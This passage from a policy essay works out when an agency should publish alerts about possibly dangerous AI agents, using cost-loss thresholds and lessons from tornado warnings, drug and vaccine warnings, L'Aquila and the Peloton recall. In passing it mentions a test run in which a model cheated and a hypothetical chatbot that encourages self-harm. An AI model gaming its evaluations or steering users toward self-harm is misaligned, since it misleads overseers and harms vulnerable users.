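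The agency doesn't always have to choose between publishing now and waiting. If users' costs also accrue evenly over the 20 days, it could publish the advice immediately and withdraw it after five days if the second test is negative. With *K* at zero, this is worth £10.0m, compared with £7.4m for leaving the advice in place and £8.2m for waiting. This approach works less well when readers treat a withdrawal as a false alarm.

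Jewson and colleagues tried their method on real temperature forecasts. It made better decisions overall than three simpler methods, although with some settings the best of them did better. Forecasters know from long records how much forecasts tend to change from one day to the next, but an AI agency would have to guess how much a second test is likely to change its view.

### A ladder of measures

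Each measure has its own threshold, so weak evidence can justify advice that imposes little burden without justifying a ban. An agency can prepare a graded set of measures before an emergency and choose among them when results arrive. The table adds two more invented measures to the example and sets *K* at zero.

| Measure | Cost | Harm averted if the agent is dangerous | Better than silence above | Best choice between |
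|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask users to report odd behaviour | £1m | £20m | 5% | 5% and 11% |
| Advise users to limit access and check logs | £10m | £100m | 10% | 11% and 73% |
| Ask users to disconnect the agent from passwords and payments | £50m | £155m | 32% | 73% and 91% |
| Ask users to suspend the agent | £200m | £320m | 62.5% | Above 91% |

The last column matters more than the one before it, because officials who compare a drastic measure only with doing nothing will choose it on too little evidence. Suspension is better than silence when the probability of danger exceeds 62.5%, but disconnecting the agent would already avert £155m of harm if the danger is real, at a quarter of the price. Suspension costs £150m more and would avert only £165m more, so the agency should prefer it to disconnection only when the probability of danger exceeds 150/165, or 91%.

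One positive result would raise the probability to 17.4% and two would raise it to 45.7%. Either would justify the advice. Three independent positive results would raise it to 77%, enough to justify disconnecting the agent, and a fourth would raise it to 93%, enough for suspension.

The harm a false alarm does to an agency's credibility is also likely to depend on the type of alert. Few people will feel misled if the agency asks for reports and nothing happens. If the lost credibility is valued at £20m for the advice and zero for a request for reports, the agency should prefer the advice only when the probability of a real threat is above 29%. After one positive result, it should ask for reports and run another test.

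*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) describes weather warnings whose levels represent increasingly severe weather. The user takes a further protective step at each level, and the cost-loss ratio is the same throughout. The levels of the AI ladder instead represent different responses to the same danger, so each measure needs a separate estimate of costs and benefits.

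No single evidence threshold suits every reader of an alert. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Similarly, a hospital that can easily switch off an AI agent should act on weaker evidence than a bank that runs its payments through the same agent. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish probabilities and leave the decision to users. An AI agency could publish its probability estimate along with advice for typical users, which others could adjust to their own costs.

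### The American grid

The *Appendix* to NTIA's 2024 study of open-weight models offers another way to match responses to evidence. It uses a grid to assess the risk that AI helps someone in the United States build a weapon. One axis shows who could build one with a model's help, from a specialist with a doctorate to an average adult. The other shows where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each cell lists possible responses: doing nothing, restricting models, restricting materials, or controlling how customers can retrain closed models.

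For example, if the materials come from a lightly regulated supplier and only someone with a doctorate could use the model to build the weapon, officials following the grid would do nothing. If a master's degree is enough, they would restrict either models or materials. NTIA presents the grid as an illustration of how officials might decide and leaves the actual thresholds to experts in each field.

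The grid is more practical than the cost-loss model because experts can investigate its inputs and nobody has to put a price on a life. It also commits an agency to a range of responses before anyone knows which company the result will hurt. But it doesn't account for uncertainty. An agency that is 30% sure that a master's degree is now enough can't use the grid to choose a response. The grid also lacks a milder option, such as advice to suppliers, between doing nothing and imposing restrictions. An agency could fix these problems by estimating the probability of each cell and adding milder measures.

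### Unknown probabilities

The invented case assumes that 5% of such agents are dangerous and that the test flags exactly 20% of safe ones, but nobody knows either figure. NTIA recommends handling deep uncertainty about AI with plans that set out possible actions, evaluations and dates for reconsidering them.

However, an agency only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. After a positive result, the advice is worthwhile if the probability before testing was above 2.7%, while suspension would require more than 29%. Officials who disagree about whether that probability was 3% or 15% should still agree to publish the advice and not to ask for suspension. If *K* is £20m, they need to settle the disagreement, because the advice is then worthwhile only above 7.7%.

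The test's error rates matter just as much. If it flags 40% of safe agents instead of 20%, an agent it flags has only a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, just short of the threshold. Small samples often leave an AI test's false-alarm rate this uncertain, and repeating the test on one agent won't show how often it flags safe agents.

Weather forecasters can correct their probabilities by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Economou and colleagues did this with 324 twelve-hour periods of rainfall. The raw forecasts had overstated the chance of the heaviest rain, and correcting them reduced the losses from warnings. AI agencies have no comparable record, so their probabilities will depend heavily on judgement, and they should expect some to be badly wrong.

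Waiting for a good record would also have drawbacks. According to *Distinguishing between skill and value in hurricane forecasting*, proving that an annual hurricane forecast has skill would take a decade or more, and users might lose the benefit of good forecasts in the meantime. An AI test could be obsolete long before it had such a record. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, an earlier draft by Economou's team, points out that not issuing a warning is itself a decision, which also applies to an agency that says nothing while it waits for a record.

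### Tests that share a flaw

The calculation for the second test assumed that the two tests were independent. AI tests often aren't, because they may share prompts, a simulated network or the language model that grades the answers. A mistake in any of these can affect both results.

Suppose the second test wrongly flags 60%, instead of 20%, of the safe agents that the first test wrongly flagged, and catches 90% of the dangerous agents that the first test caught. The probability of danger after two positive results is then 24%, rather than the 45.7% calculated by assuming independence. With *K* at £20m, an agency that assumed independence would publish the advice by mistake, because 24% is below the 25% threshold. Even with *K* at zero, waiting for the second test would be worthwhile only if delay lost less than 11% of the benefit, compared with 25% for an independent test.

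A different kind of test run by a different team is therefore worth more than a repeat of the first one. The method of combining the results also matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares several formulas for merging separate probability judgements into one. Four lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50% but can lead to different decisions at other thresholds. Alerts with little downside tend to have thresholds far below 50%, so the choice of formula can determine whether the agency issues one.

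### Catastrophic losses

When the possible loss is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. If suspending the agent would avert a loss of £20bn instead of £320m, for example, the threshold would be 1%. Even a negative result on the quick test leaves a 1.3% chance of danger, so on this reasoning the agency should ask for suspension whatever the test finds, and doesn't need to run it.

Before accepting that conclusion, an official should check whether £20bn is the average harm averted or the worst case. Suppose one dangerous agent in 1,000 would cause a £100bn catastrophe, which adds £100m to the average loss from a dangerous agent. If suspension also averts 80% of this added loss, the threshold for suspension falls only from 62.5% to 50%. If instead one dangerous agent in ten would cause the catastrophe, the threshold is 2.4%, and the agency should ask for suspension before running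 any test. Testing a single agent cannot settle whether the true figure is closer to one in 1,000 or one in ten, and much of the disagreement about extreme AI risks is about numbers like this.

Large stakes can also raise the cost of a false alarm. If people ignored later warnings of catastrophe because this one was wrong, *K* could also be billions of pounds. If the benefit is £20bn and *K* is £5bn, the threshold for suspension is about 21%, so one positive result would not be enough.

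Another problem is that the cost-loss model minimises average cost over many decisions. That suits a council that decides every night whether to grit its roads, but a country may not recover from a single catastrophe. Richardson shows that risk-averse users, who will pay extra to avoid a large loss, should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. A government can reasonably be risk-averse about irreversible harm, but it should say so and show how far this lowered the threshold. Otherwise officials could use risk aversion to justify any alert.

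### A developer wrongly named

The calculation so far also ignores the harm to the developer if the agent is safe. Suppose a false alarm costs the company £30m in profit, of which its rivals gain £20m. The net loss to the economy is £10m, which raises the threshold for the advice from 10% to 18%, slightly above the 17.4% chance that the agent is dangerous. Counting the developer's full £30m loss raises the threshold to 31%.

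Economists would normally use the £10m, since the other £20m only moves between companies. But one company would lose the whole £30m over a flaw it didn't have, and the formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. An agency can reduce this cost by contacting the developer before publishing, if that doesn't take too long. German courts would probably not accept a favourable calculation as an excuse for not contacting the developer.

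### The precautionary principle

Some people reject this weighing of consequences and prefer the precautionary principle, which broadly means guarding against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Germany adopted an early version in its environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and the EU treaty makes it a basis of EU environmental policy.

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) quotes the weak form from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong form, in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein notes in a shorter Cato Institute article that the strong form is not limited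 to serious or irreversible damage.

The weak form fits the ladder well. Under it, an agency could not delay merely because the evidence is incomplete, but it could still wait for a test that is likely to change its decision.

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he thinks forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because they all carry risks. Suspending an AI agent might protect hospitals from attackers, but if hospitals also use the agent to find and fix flaws in their software, suspending it would leave those flaws open. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind and neglect probabilities. Interested parties can also exploit the principle. He gives the example of European farmers who invoke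 precaution against American competitors growing genetically modified crops, and an AI company could do the same to a rival.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can point to cases in which governments acted too late. Sunstein himself cites a collection of such cases, including asbestos and the drug DES, and he accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. He objects to a rule that considers the risks on only one side. But an agency makes the opposite mistake if it calculates the costs of an alert precisely and leaves out harms it can't measure.

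For AI, the best argument for moving the burden of proof is that developers hold much of the evidence. If uncertainty always counts against an alert, a developer gains by withholding its test results. Requiring developers to prove safety would go too far, because tests can't prove it. But an agency can treat a refusal to share results as evidence if developers of dangerous systems are more likely than others to refuse. In the invented case, if developers of dangerous agents were 1.7 times as likely to refuse as other developers, a refusal combined with a positive test would put the probability of danger at 26%. That would justify the advice even if *K* were £20m.

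A threshold could also help American officials accused of being "overly precautionary" under Executive Order 14303. If their agency had published its threshold and cost estimates, it could respond by showing that the probability of danger met the threshold.

Other critics object to pricing harm at all. A critic of Sunstein in America Magazine complains that regulators who rely on people's willingness to pay value the lives of wealthy people ten times as highly as those of the poor. An AI agency that estimated *L* from willingness to pay would demand stronger evidence before warning poorer users, so it should give every life the same value. The same critic accuses Sunstein of denying people's right to know about risks if they would respond irrationally. The formula does allow an agency to withhold a warning for that reason, because an overreaction raises *C* and therefore the threshold. An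 agency that accepts a right to know could publish the test result even when the evidence is too weak to justify any advice.

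## What false alarms and missed warnings have cost

Nobody has measured the harm caused by mistaken AI alerts. Agencies have issued very few alerts, and researchers have not studied what readers did in response. An agency that wants to know how much a false alarm damages its credibility, or how much harm its advice prevents, has to look at fields where officials have warned the public for decades and sometimes measured the results.

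The figures from those fields don't apply to AI. A tornado warning usually ends within an hour, and people soon learn whether a tornado came, whereas a company that disconnects an AI agent may never find out whether the agent was dangerous. The lessons about behaviour are more likely to apply. People judge a warning partly by earlier ones, and they often respond in ways its writers did not intend.

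### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado, but this false-alarm ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect. Their regression on casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 controlled for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

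Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and counting them doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the regression cannot show whether the victims ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression didn't control for, such as having tornadoes that are harder to predict.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. They compared the answers with each county's record of tornado warnings over the previous five years. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a participant's county had been false, but participants estimated 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual rate.

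The real ratio also did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, for example by sheltering or collecting supplies. People who *perceived* more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because cautious people pay attention to every warning and so notice more of the false ones. Participants reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

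Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be overblown, and that forecasters who are undecided should issue the warning. However, their figures don't rule out a modest cry-wolf effect. Between a county where three-quarters of warnings were false and one where all of them were, the 95% interval for the change in people's odds of acting runs from a 7% fall to a 43% rise in the first two surveys, and from a 15% fall to a 36% rise in the other two. If 60% of people would normally act, a 15% fall in the odds would increase the share who do nothing from 40% to 44%, leaving a tenth more people exposed. That increase is not far below the smallest effect on deaths that Simmons and Sutter found.

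The studies also measured different things in different periods. The surveys relied on what participants remembered doing and could not include people killed by tornadoes. Until 2007 the National Weather Service warned whole counties, so many people heard warnings about storms that were far away. It now warns only the area in a storm's path, and by 2016 many people could check the radar on their phones. The south-east may also be unusual. Almost a third of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, which makes it harder to detect any effect of a higher false-alarm ratio.

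Other research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues describe a survey of 804 people in which those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although they too had little idea of the actual false alarm ratio. Many did not count a warning as false if the storm had only changed direction. In another study, both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced people's trust in the weather service and their intention to respond to the next warning.

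That last result affects the alert threshold because the earlier calculation included the credibility the agency loses through false alarms but not through missed warnings. If a missed warning also did £20m of damage to the agency's credibility, the threshold for advising users to limit the invented AI agent's access would fall from 25% to about 21%.

American tornado forecasters now demand more evidence before they issue a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they miss more tornadoes than they used to and give people less time to take cover. One scientist explained that the forecasters had not become more skilled but had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. An agency that reports a drop in false alarms should therefore also publish its missed warnings.

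Tornado warnings are costly partly because they cover large areas. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. Smaller warning areas reduce this cost even if forecasters are wrong just as often. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people assumed the warning was a false alarm when no tornado had come yet.

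Notices to security teams are the AI alerts most like tornado warnings. The same people receive them repeatedly, can often check them against their own logs, and will learn how reliable the sender is. Lim and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Roulston and Smith assumed much the same in their model of the boy who cried wolf. A security team that has spent three weekends disconnecting harmless software will probably be less grateful for the warnings than a family that spent half an hour in a cellar. A notice about "AI agents" in general is like a tornado warning for a whole county, so the agency can reduce the burden by naming the affected versions and settings.

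### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that antidepressants increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The FDA had much better evidence than any AI agency has had for an alert. According to The Hospitalist, it pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials covering more than 4,400 patients. The risk was 4% for those taking the drugs and 2% for those taking a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide.

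With its warnings about antidepressants, the FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, not to stop treating them. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of the warnings' effects and reviewed the 11 whose designs met its criteria for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors had monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they had.

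Several of the studies found that young people received less care. Doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts, then rose, as did suicides. Soumerai and colleagues have called on the FDA to reconsider the boxed warning and replace it with a routine one.

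Soumerai's team suggests that the FDA warning frightened both doctors and patients, according to Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024). An article from the Cato Institute adds that doctors had a legal motive to give a vaguer diagnosis than major depression, because the guidelines for major depression suggested a drug with a frightening label.

Defenders of the warning dispute that it caused any deaths. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) point out that a well-known 2007 study blamed the warning for a rise in youth suicides during 2004, although the FDA did not issue it until October of that year. Suicide rates then stayed almost level in 2005, when they should have risen further if the warning was to blame. Spielmans and his colleagues also consider drug poisonings a poor measure of suicide attempts, and find it illogical that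 fewer prescriptions would lead to more poisonings with prescription drugs.

The two sides even disagree about whether treatment fell by much. Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, note that antidepressant use among young people in one large study fell by less than one percentage point, and that prescription rates had recovered by 2009. But fewer than 2% of the adolescents in that study were taking the drugs just before the warnings, so the relative fall was more than 30%. Both figures are accurate, and each side chose the one that supported its case.

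These criticisms came before the 2024 review, which excluded 23 weaker studies. The main problem is still that researchers cannot randomly assign a national warning as they can a drug, and many other things that affect young people's mental health changed in the same years. The evidence that the warning reduced treatment is fairly strong. The drop in treatment plausibly led to more suicides, but nobody has shown this conclusively.

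The FDA's finding was accurate, so most of the likely harm came from the wording and the advice. The original warning emphasised the risk of taking the drug and gave much less prominence to the risk of leaving depression untreated. Suppose the warning leads 300 young patients to go without an antidepressant they would otherwise have been prescribed. At the rates in the trials, about six of them avoid suicidal thoughts or behaviour that the drug would have caused, but all 300 lose whatever benefit it would have brought. The advice to monitor patients also gave doctors more work, which they could avoid by not prescribing.

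Regulators have since tried to fix both problems. When the FDA extended the warning to people under 25 in 2007, it added that depression itself increases the risk of suicide, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. In October 2026 the UK's medicines regulator announced new boxed warnings for patient leaflets. Origo's *Komoly kockázatai lehetnek ennek a gyógyszernek, figyelmeztetnek az orvosok* (2026) reports that the leaflets will explain where to get help, and that doctors must discuss the risk when they start treatment or change the dose. The regulator also told patients not to stop taking the drugs suddenly, advice that gives frightened readers a safer alternative to quitting.

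Warnings to chatbot users carry the same danger. Suppose a government warns that a popular chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm in long conversations. Some users who rely on it for company or advice will stop using it, and those with nobody else to talk to may end up worse off. Others will switch to a chatbot that nobody has tested. The government should therefore name an alternative, such as a crisis line. It should also find out what users do after the warning, because counting how many leave the chatbot would not show whether the warning helped them.

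Businesses also use AI for protection, like the hospitals that rely on an agent to fix flaws in their software. A notice to them should explain how to keep that protection running with less access, or what to use instead.

### The vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. By then, about 6.8 million doses had been given, and six women had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot. One of them had died. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots.

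In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% after it. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed, which suggests that most people understood that the pause concerned one product. Later that month, KFF, a health policy organisation, found that about one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind in some way about getting vaccinated.

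The effect on actual vaccinations is harder to determine. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in the same week as the pause and then declined. But by then many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their first dose, and Johnson & Johnson had supplied fewer than 5% of the doses given. Its deliveries were also falling because of problems at a factory. Simply comparing the weeks before and after would mean attributing the whole decline to the pause.

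The April 2021 pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations responded to a real risk of a rare clotting disorder. By the time the pause ended, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, more than twice the rate that had prompted it. By spring 2022 there were 60 cases, including nine deaths, and the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one. Someone who remembers only that the agencies lifted the pause after ten days could easily mistake it for a false alarm.

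The agencies also told recent recipients which symptoms to look out for, and warned doctors that heparin, a common treatment for blood clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Doctors could act on this advice immediately, and it would have been worth publishing even if the agencies had let vaccinations continue.

The avoidable harm probably came from how broad the pause was. The risk turned out to be about seven cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and about one per million among older women. A narrower pause might have let clinics keep vaccinating older people, including housebound patients for whom a single dose was especially convenient. But on 13 April the agencies knew of only six cases, all in women aged 18 to 48, and could not be sure that other groups were safe. A broad pause was easier to defend for a few days than it would have been for a few months.

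A request to suspend one AI agent while testers investigate is similar. Most users can switch to another product for a week, as most Americans could get another vaccine, so a short pause does little harm. It does much more harm when there is no substitute or when switching takes longer than the pause. The agency should state which other models it has tested and found free of the flaw, and which it has not tested, so that users can choose a replacement. It should also publish any protective advice for people already exposed, such as changing their passwords, without waiting to decide on the suspension.

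### False reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, months of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician made the fear worse by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March, the government's Civil Protection Department brought leading scientists to the city for a meeting. Before it began, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. When the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine, he agreed.

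Just after 3:30 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of the dead testified that their families used to go outside after a strong tremor, as people in the area had long done. They felt two tremors in the hours before the earthquake but stayed indoors because officials had reassured them.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He held that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance, which led 29 of the victims to stay inside. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the judge had not convicted the men for failing to predict one. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, who had given the reassuring message, to a suspended two years. Italy's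 highest court upheld the ruling a year later.

The courts disagreed about who was responsible, but the claim about energy was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 earthquake, so the earlier tremors could hardly have used up the energy for a large one. A cluster of small earthquakes makes a large one more likely, though it usually remains improbable. If the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week from one in 50,000 to one in 500, it would have been accurate to say that a large earthquake was unlikely, but not that there was no danger.

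This difference matters because some precautions available to people in L'Aquila were much less disruptive than others. A one in 500 chance of a major earthquake would probably not justify evacuating a city of 70,000 people for weeks, but it might easily justify a family spending a night in the car after a strong tremor. The officials could have described the risk accurately and let people take their own precautions, without ordering anyone to do so. The harm came from both the error and the lack of advice, because the false explanation led people to abandon the one protective habit they had and the officials offered nothing to replace it.

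Many people would have been asleep indoors that night whatever officials had said, so the reassurance can't be blamed for every death. Relatives were also trying to reconstruct the reasons for a decision after a terrible loss, and their accounts may not be accurate. The case for blaming the reassurance is strongest for families who had gone outside after earlier tremors but stopped after the interview.

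A reassuring statement needs as much evidence as a warning, and sometimes more. In January 2024 the FDA found no link between a group of weight-loss drugs, including Wegovy, and suicidal thoughts, but said it could not rule out that "a small risk may exist" (Associated Press, *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn't carry suicide warnings, FDA says*). It did not ask the makers to remove the suicide warnings until January 2026, after a review of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients (HealthDay, *FDA Moves to Remove Suicide Warnings From GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs*, 2026).

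AI agencies will often feel pressure to reassure people, for example when an alarming video of an AI agent spreads online and a minister wants to calm the public. If an agency says "our tests found no cause for concern", a company could restore the agent's access to the company's passwords or stop checking the agent's logs. But 100 test sessions without a leak would rule out only leak rates above about 3%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 sessions without a leak, under conditions close to customers' actual use. An agency that has run only 100 sessions should say so and advise companies to keep their existing precautions.

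## How much review to require before publication

In L'Aquila, Bernardo De Bernardinis gave a reassuring interview before the scientists' meeting began. If he had spoken to one of them first, he might have dropped the false claim that the tremors were discharging energy, and the delay would have harmed nobody. Delaying a warning for review can cause harm, however, because people remain exposed to the danger while an agency checks it.

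Delaying advice for review can reduce its benefit. In the hypothetical case of the AI agent that might let outsiders take control of it, advice to limit the agent's access had an expected benefit of £7.4m after one positive test. If the harm would occur evenly over 20 days, each day of review reduces that benefit by about £0.9m, and after eight and a half days the advice is no longer worth publishing.

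Short checks cost far less. An hour's delay costs about £36,000. If a serious error would do £20m of damage, an hour-long check is worthwhile even if it prevents only one such error in every 550 notices.

### What each kind of review catches

In internal replication, a colleague who did not run the test repeats it, or at least recalculates the figures and reads the records behind the main finding. This catches wrong sums, mislabelled models and runs in which the model cheated, but not a flaw in a method the whole team uses. Recalculating a few figures may take an hour, while rerunning a long test can take days.

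A fact check by the developer catches mistakes about the product. In the invented case of Larch, one phone call to the developer would have revealed that the agency had tested a version with reduced safeguards. The developer can also spot a badly configured copy of its model, but it has little reason to point out errors in its favour.

Outside peer reviewers are better placed to question the method and the conclusions. They can ask whether results from one simulated network apply to real ones, or whether the authors have ignored an obvious alternative explanation. Outside review usually takes longer because the reviewers have to learn what the agency did.

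Security reviewers look for details that would help an attacker or expose a confidential source, so even a completely accurate report can fail their review.

Ministerial clearance is the least useful check on accuracy. A minister's office may notice a legal problem or a conflict with a diplomatic negotiation, but it is unlikely to find a mistake in a hacking test. Ministers can also introduce mistakes, as when Howard Lutnick used results from three DeepSeek models to argue that foreign AI in general was dangerous. Each clearance also gives a minister a chance to delay an awkward result.

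### The Peer Review Bulletin

American agencies have had common rules on outside review since December 2004, when OMB issued its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005). Before then, some agencies had no formal policy, and others did not always follow theirs. The bulletin requires agencies to have specialists review influential science before publication, and nobody who worked on a document may review it.

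The bulletin has two tiers of review requirements. The lower tier covers all "influential" scientific information, as OMB's quality guidelines define the term. The agency chooses the form of review, but it must publish the reviewers' names and affiliations, their report and the instructions it gave them.

The upper tier covers "highly influential scientific assessments". These evaluate a body of knowledge, and they either could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. For these assessments, the agency must also give reviewers enough background to understand its data and assumptions, invite public comment where feasible, and reply to the reviewers in writing. It normally cannot use its own scientists as reviewers.

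An official judgement of how dangerous a leading AI model is would probably belong in the upper tier, since nearly everything in this field is novel or controversial. A bare table of test scores might not count as an assessment. OMB kept significant authority to decide what is highly influential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*. Some commenters on the revised draft thought OMB's changes had not gone far enough, while others thought the changes had significantly weakened the bulletin.

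OMB asks reviewers to assess the science and leave policy to the government. Reviewers should check that the agency has described the uncertainties clearly and explained how they might affect its conclusions. They should not advise on how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much precaution to take. An outside expert reviewing an AI alert could therefore judge whether one success in ten runs supports a sentence in it, but not whether the alert threshold should be 10% or 25%.

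Inviting public comment, as NIST does for its draft guidance on AI testing, does not count as peer review. OMB points out that the people who know most about a subject may not respond.

The bulletin sets no time limit for a review. According to the bulletin, letters from individual experts are generally quicker than a panel, and more suitable when an early leak could do harm. Panels tend to deliberate more, and their members can learn from each other.

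Agencies can skip peer review for some national security information and for health or safety publications that they judge to be time-sensitive. OMB's example of a time-sensitive publication is findings from a recent clinical trial whose design was adequately peer reviewed before the trial began. AI agencies could copy this approach. Months before a model appears, outside experts could examine the hacking tasks, the scoring and the rules for stopping a test. When the model arrives, reviewers would need to check only the results and conclusions, which a few people could do in a day.

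A weakness of the exemption for time-sensitive publications is that it doesn't require a later review. When an agency head defers a review for a compelling reason, the agency must still arrange one as soon as practicable. Agencies must also report each year how often they waived or deferred review and how long the deferred reviews took, but they don't have to count exemptions. A center could therefore exempt every AI alert, never have one reviewed, and truthfully report no waivers or deferrals. The main limit on this is that a later publication of the same information isn't automatically exempt.

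### How section 6(b) works

The bulletin gives companies no right to see a draft that concerns them. Makers of consumer products have had such a right for decades under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act.

At least 15 days before the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally send the company a summary and give it a reasonable chance to comment. CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Consumer Product Safety Act. If the company asks, CPSC must publish the company's comments, or a summary of them, alongside its own statement.

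If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and CPSC decides to publish it anyway, CPSC must give the company at least five more days' notice. During that time the company can ask a federal court to block publication. The court may do so if CPSC has not taken the reasonable steps the law requires. If CPSC requests a fast decision, the court must rule within 30 days. If each step followed the last and CPSC waited for the ruling, a dispute could take about 50 days.

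CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. In 2008, Congress halved the two periods and stopped requiring CPSC to print the finding in the *Federal Register*. Some cases are exempt from these rules, such as products that CPSC has reasonable cause to believe break a safety rule.

### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ was a home treadmill whose moving belt could pull children, pets and objects under the back of the machine. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later alleged that Peloton had known of such incidents since December 2018 but did not report them until March 2021. By then the company knew of more than 150, including a child's death and 13 injuries, according to Product Safety Letter's *Peloton to Pay $19M+ to Settle Reporting and Post-Recall Sales Allegations* (2023).

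On 18 March 2021 Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, made a public statement about the death, and CPSC announced an investigation. More than three weeks later, Representative Schakowsky (2021) complained to the agency that consumers had no further guidance. Gizmodo, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Peloton was meanwhile negotiating over the wording and timing of a warning.

Peloton and CPSC disagreed about whether the treadmill or careless users had caused the incidents. According to Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021), Peloton also refused to hand over victims' personal details without a subpoena, which Foley defended as protecting customers' privacy. The company said it would have joined CPSC in a statement if it could have corrected inaccuracies.

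On 17 April CPSC issued an urgent warning, using the exception for public health and safety. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) reproduces the warning, in which the agency cited 39 incidents and told people with small children or pets at home to stop using the machine. It advised anyone who had to continue to use the treadmill in a locked room, then unplug it and hide its safety key.

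As section 6(b) requires, CPSC included Peloton's reply in the same notice. The company called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe for home use if people followed the instructions. CPSC believed at least one incident had happened while a parent was running on the machine, so locking it between uses would not have been enough.

Peloton's shares fell 10% on the following Monday (Wahba, 2021, *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*). On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, the company recalled about 125,000 treadmills. By then it had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including 29 of injuries to children. In a joint announcement published by CPSC (2021), Foley apologised and said Peloton had been wrong to resist a recall at first. The company later agreed to pay a $19,065,000 penalty for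 failing to report the defect immediately and for distributing recalled treadmills (CPSC, 2023, *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty*).

### Whether section 6(b) does more harm than good

Robert Adler, CPSC's acting chairman at the time of the recall, blamed such delays on section 6(b), which he called a "gag order" that forces CPSC to negotiate with companies, often for weeks, before it can issue any safety warning (*Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*, 2021). He added that no other federal health and safety agency faces this restriction. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) had already called for repeal, arguing that companies had an "effective veto" over what the agency released. Five days after the Peloton warning, members of Congress introduced bills to repeal the section.

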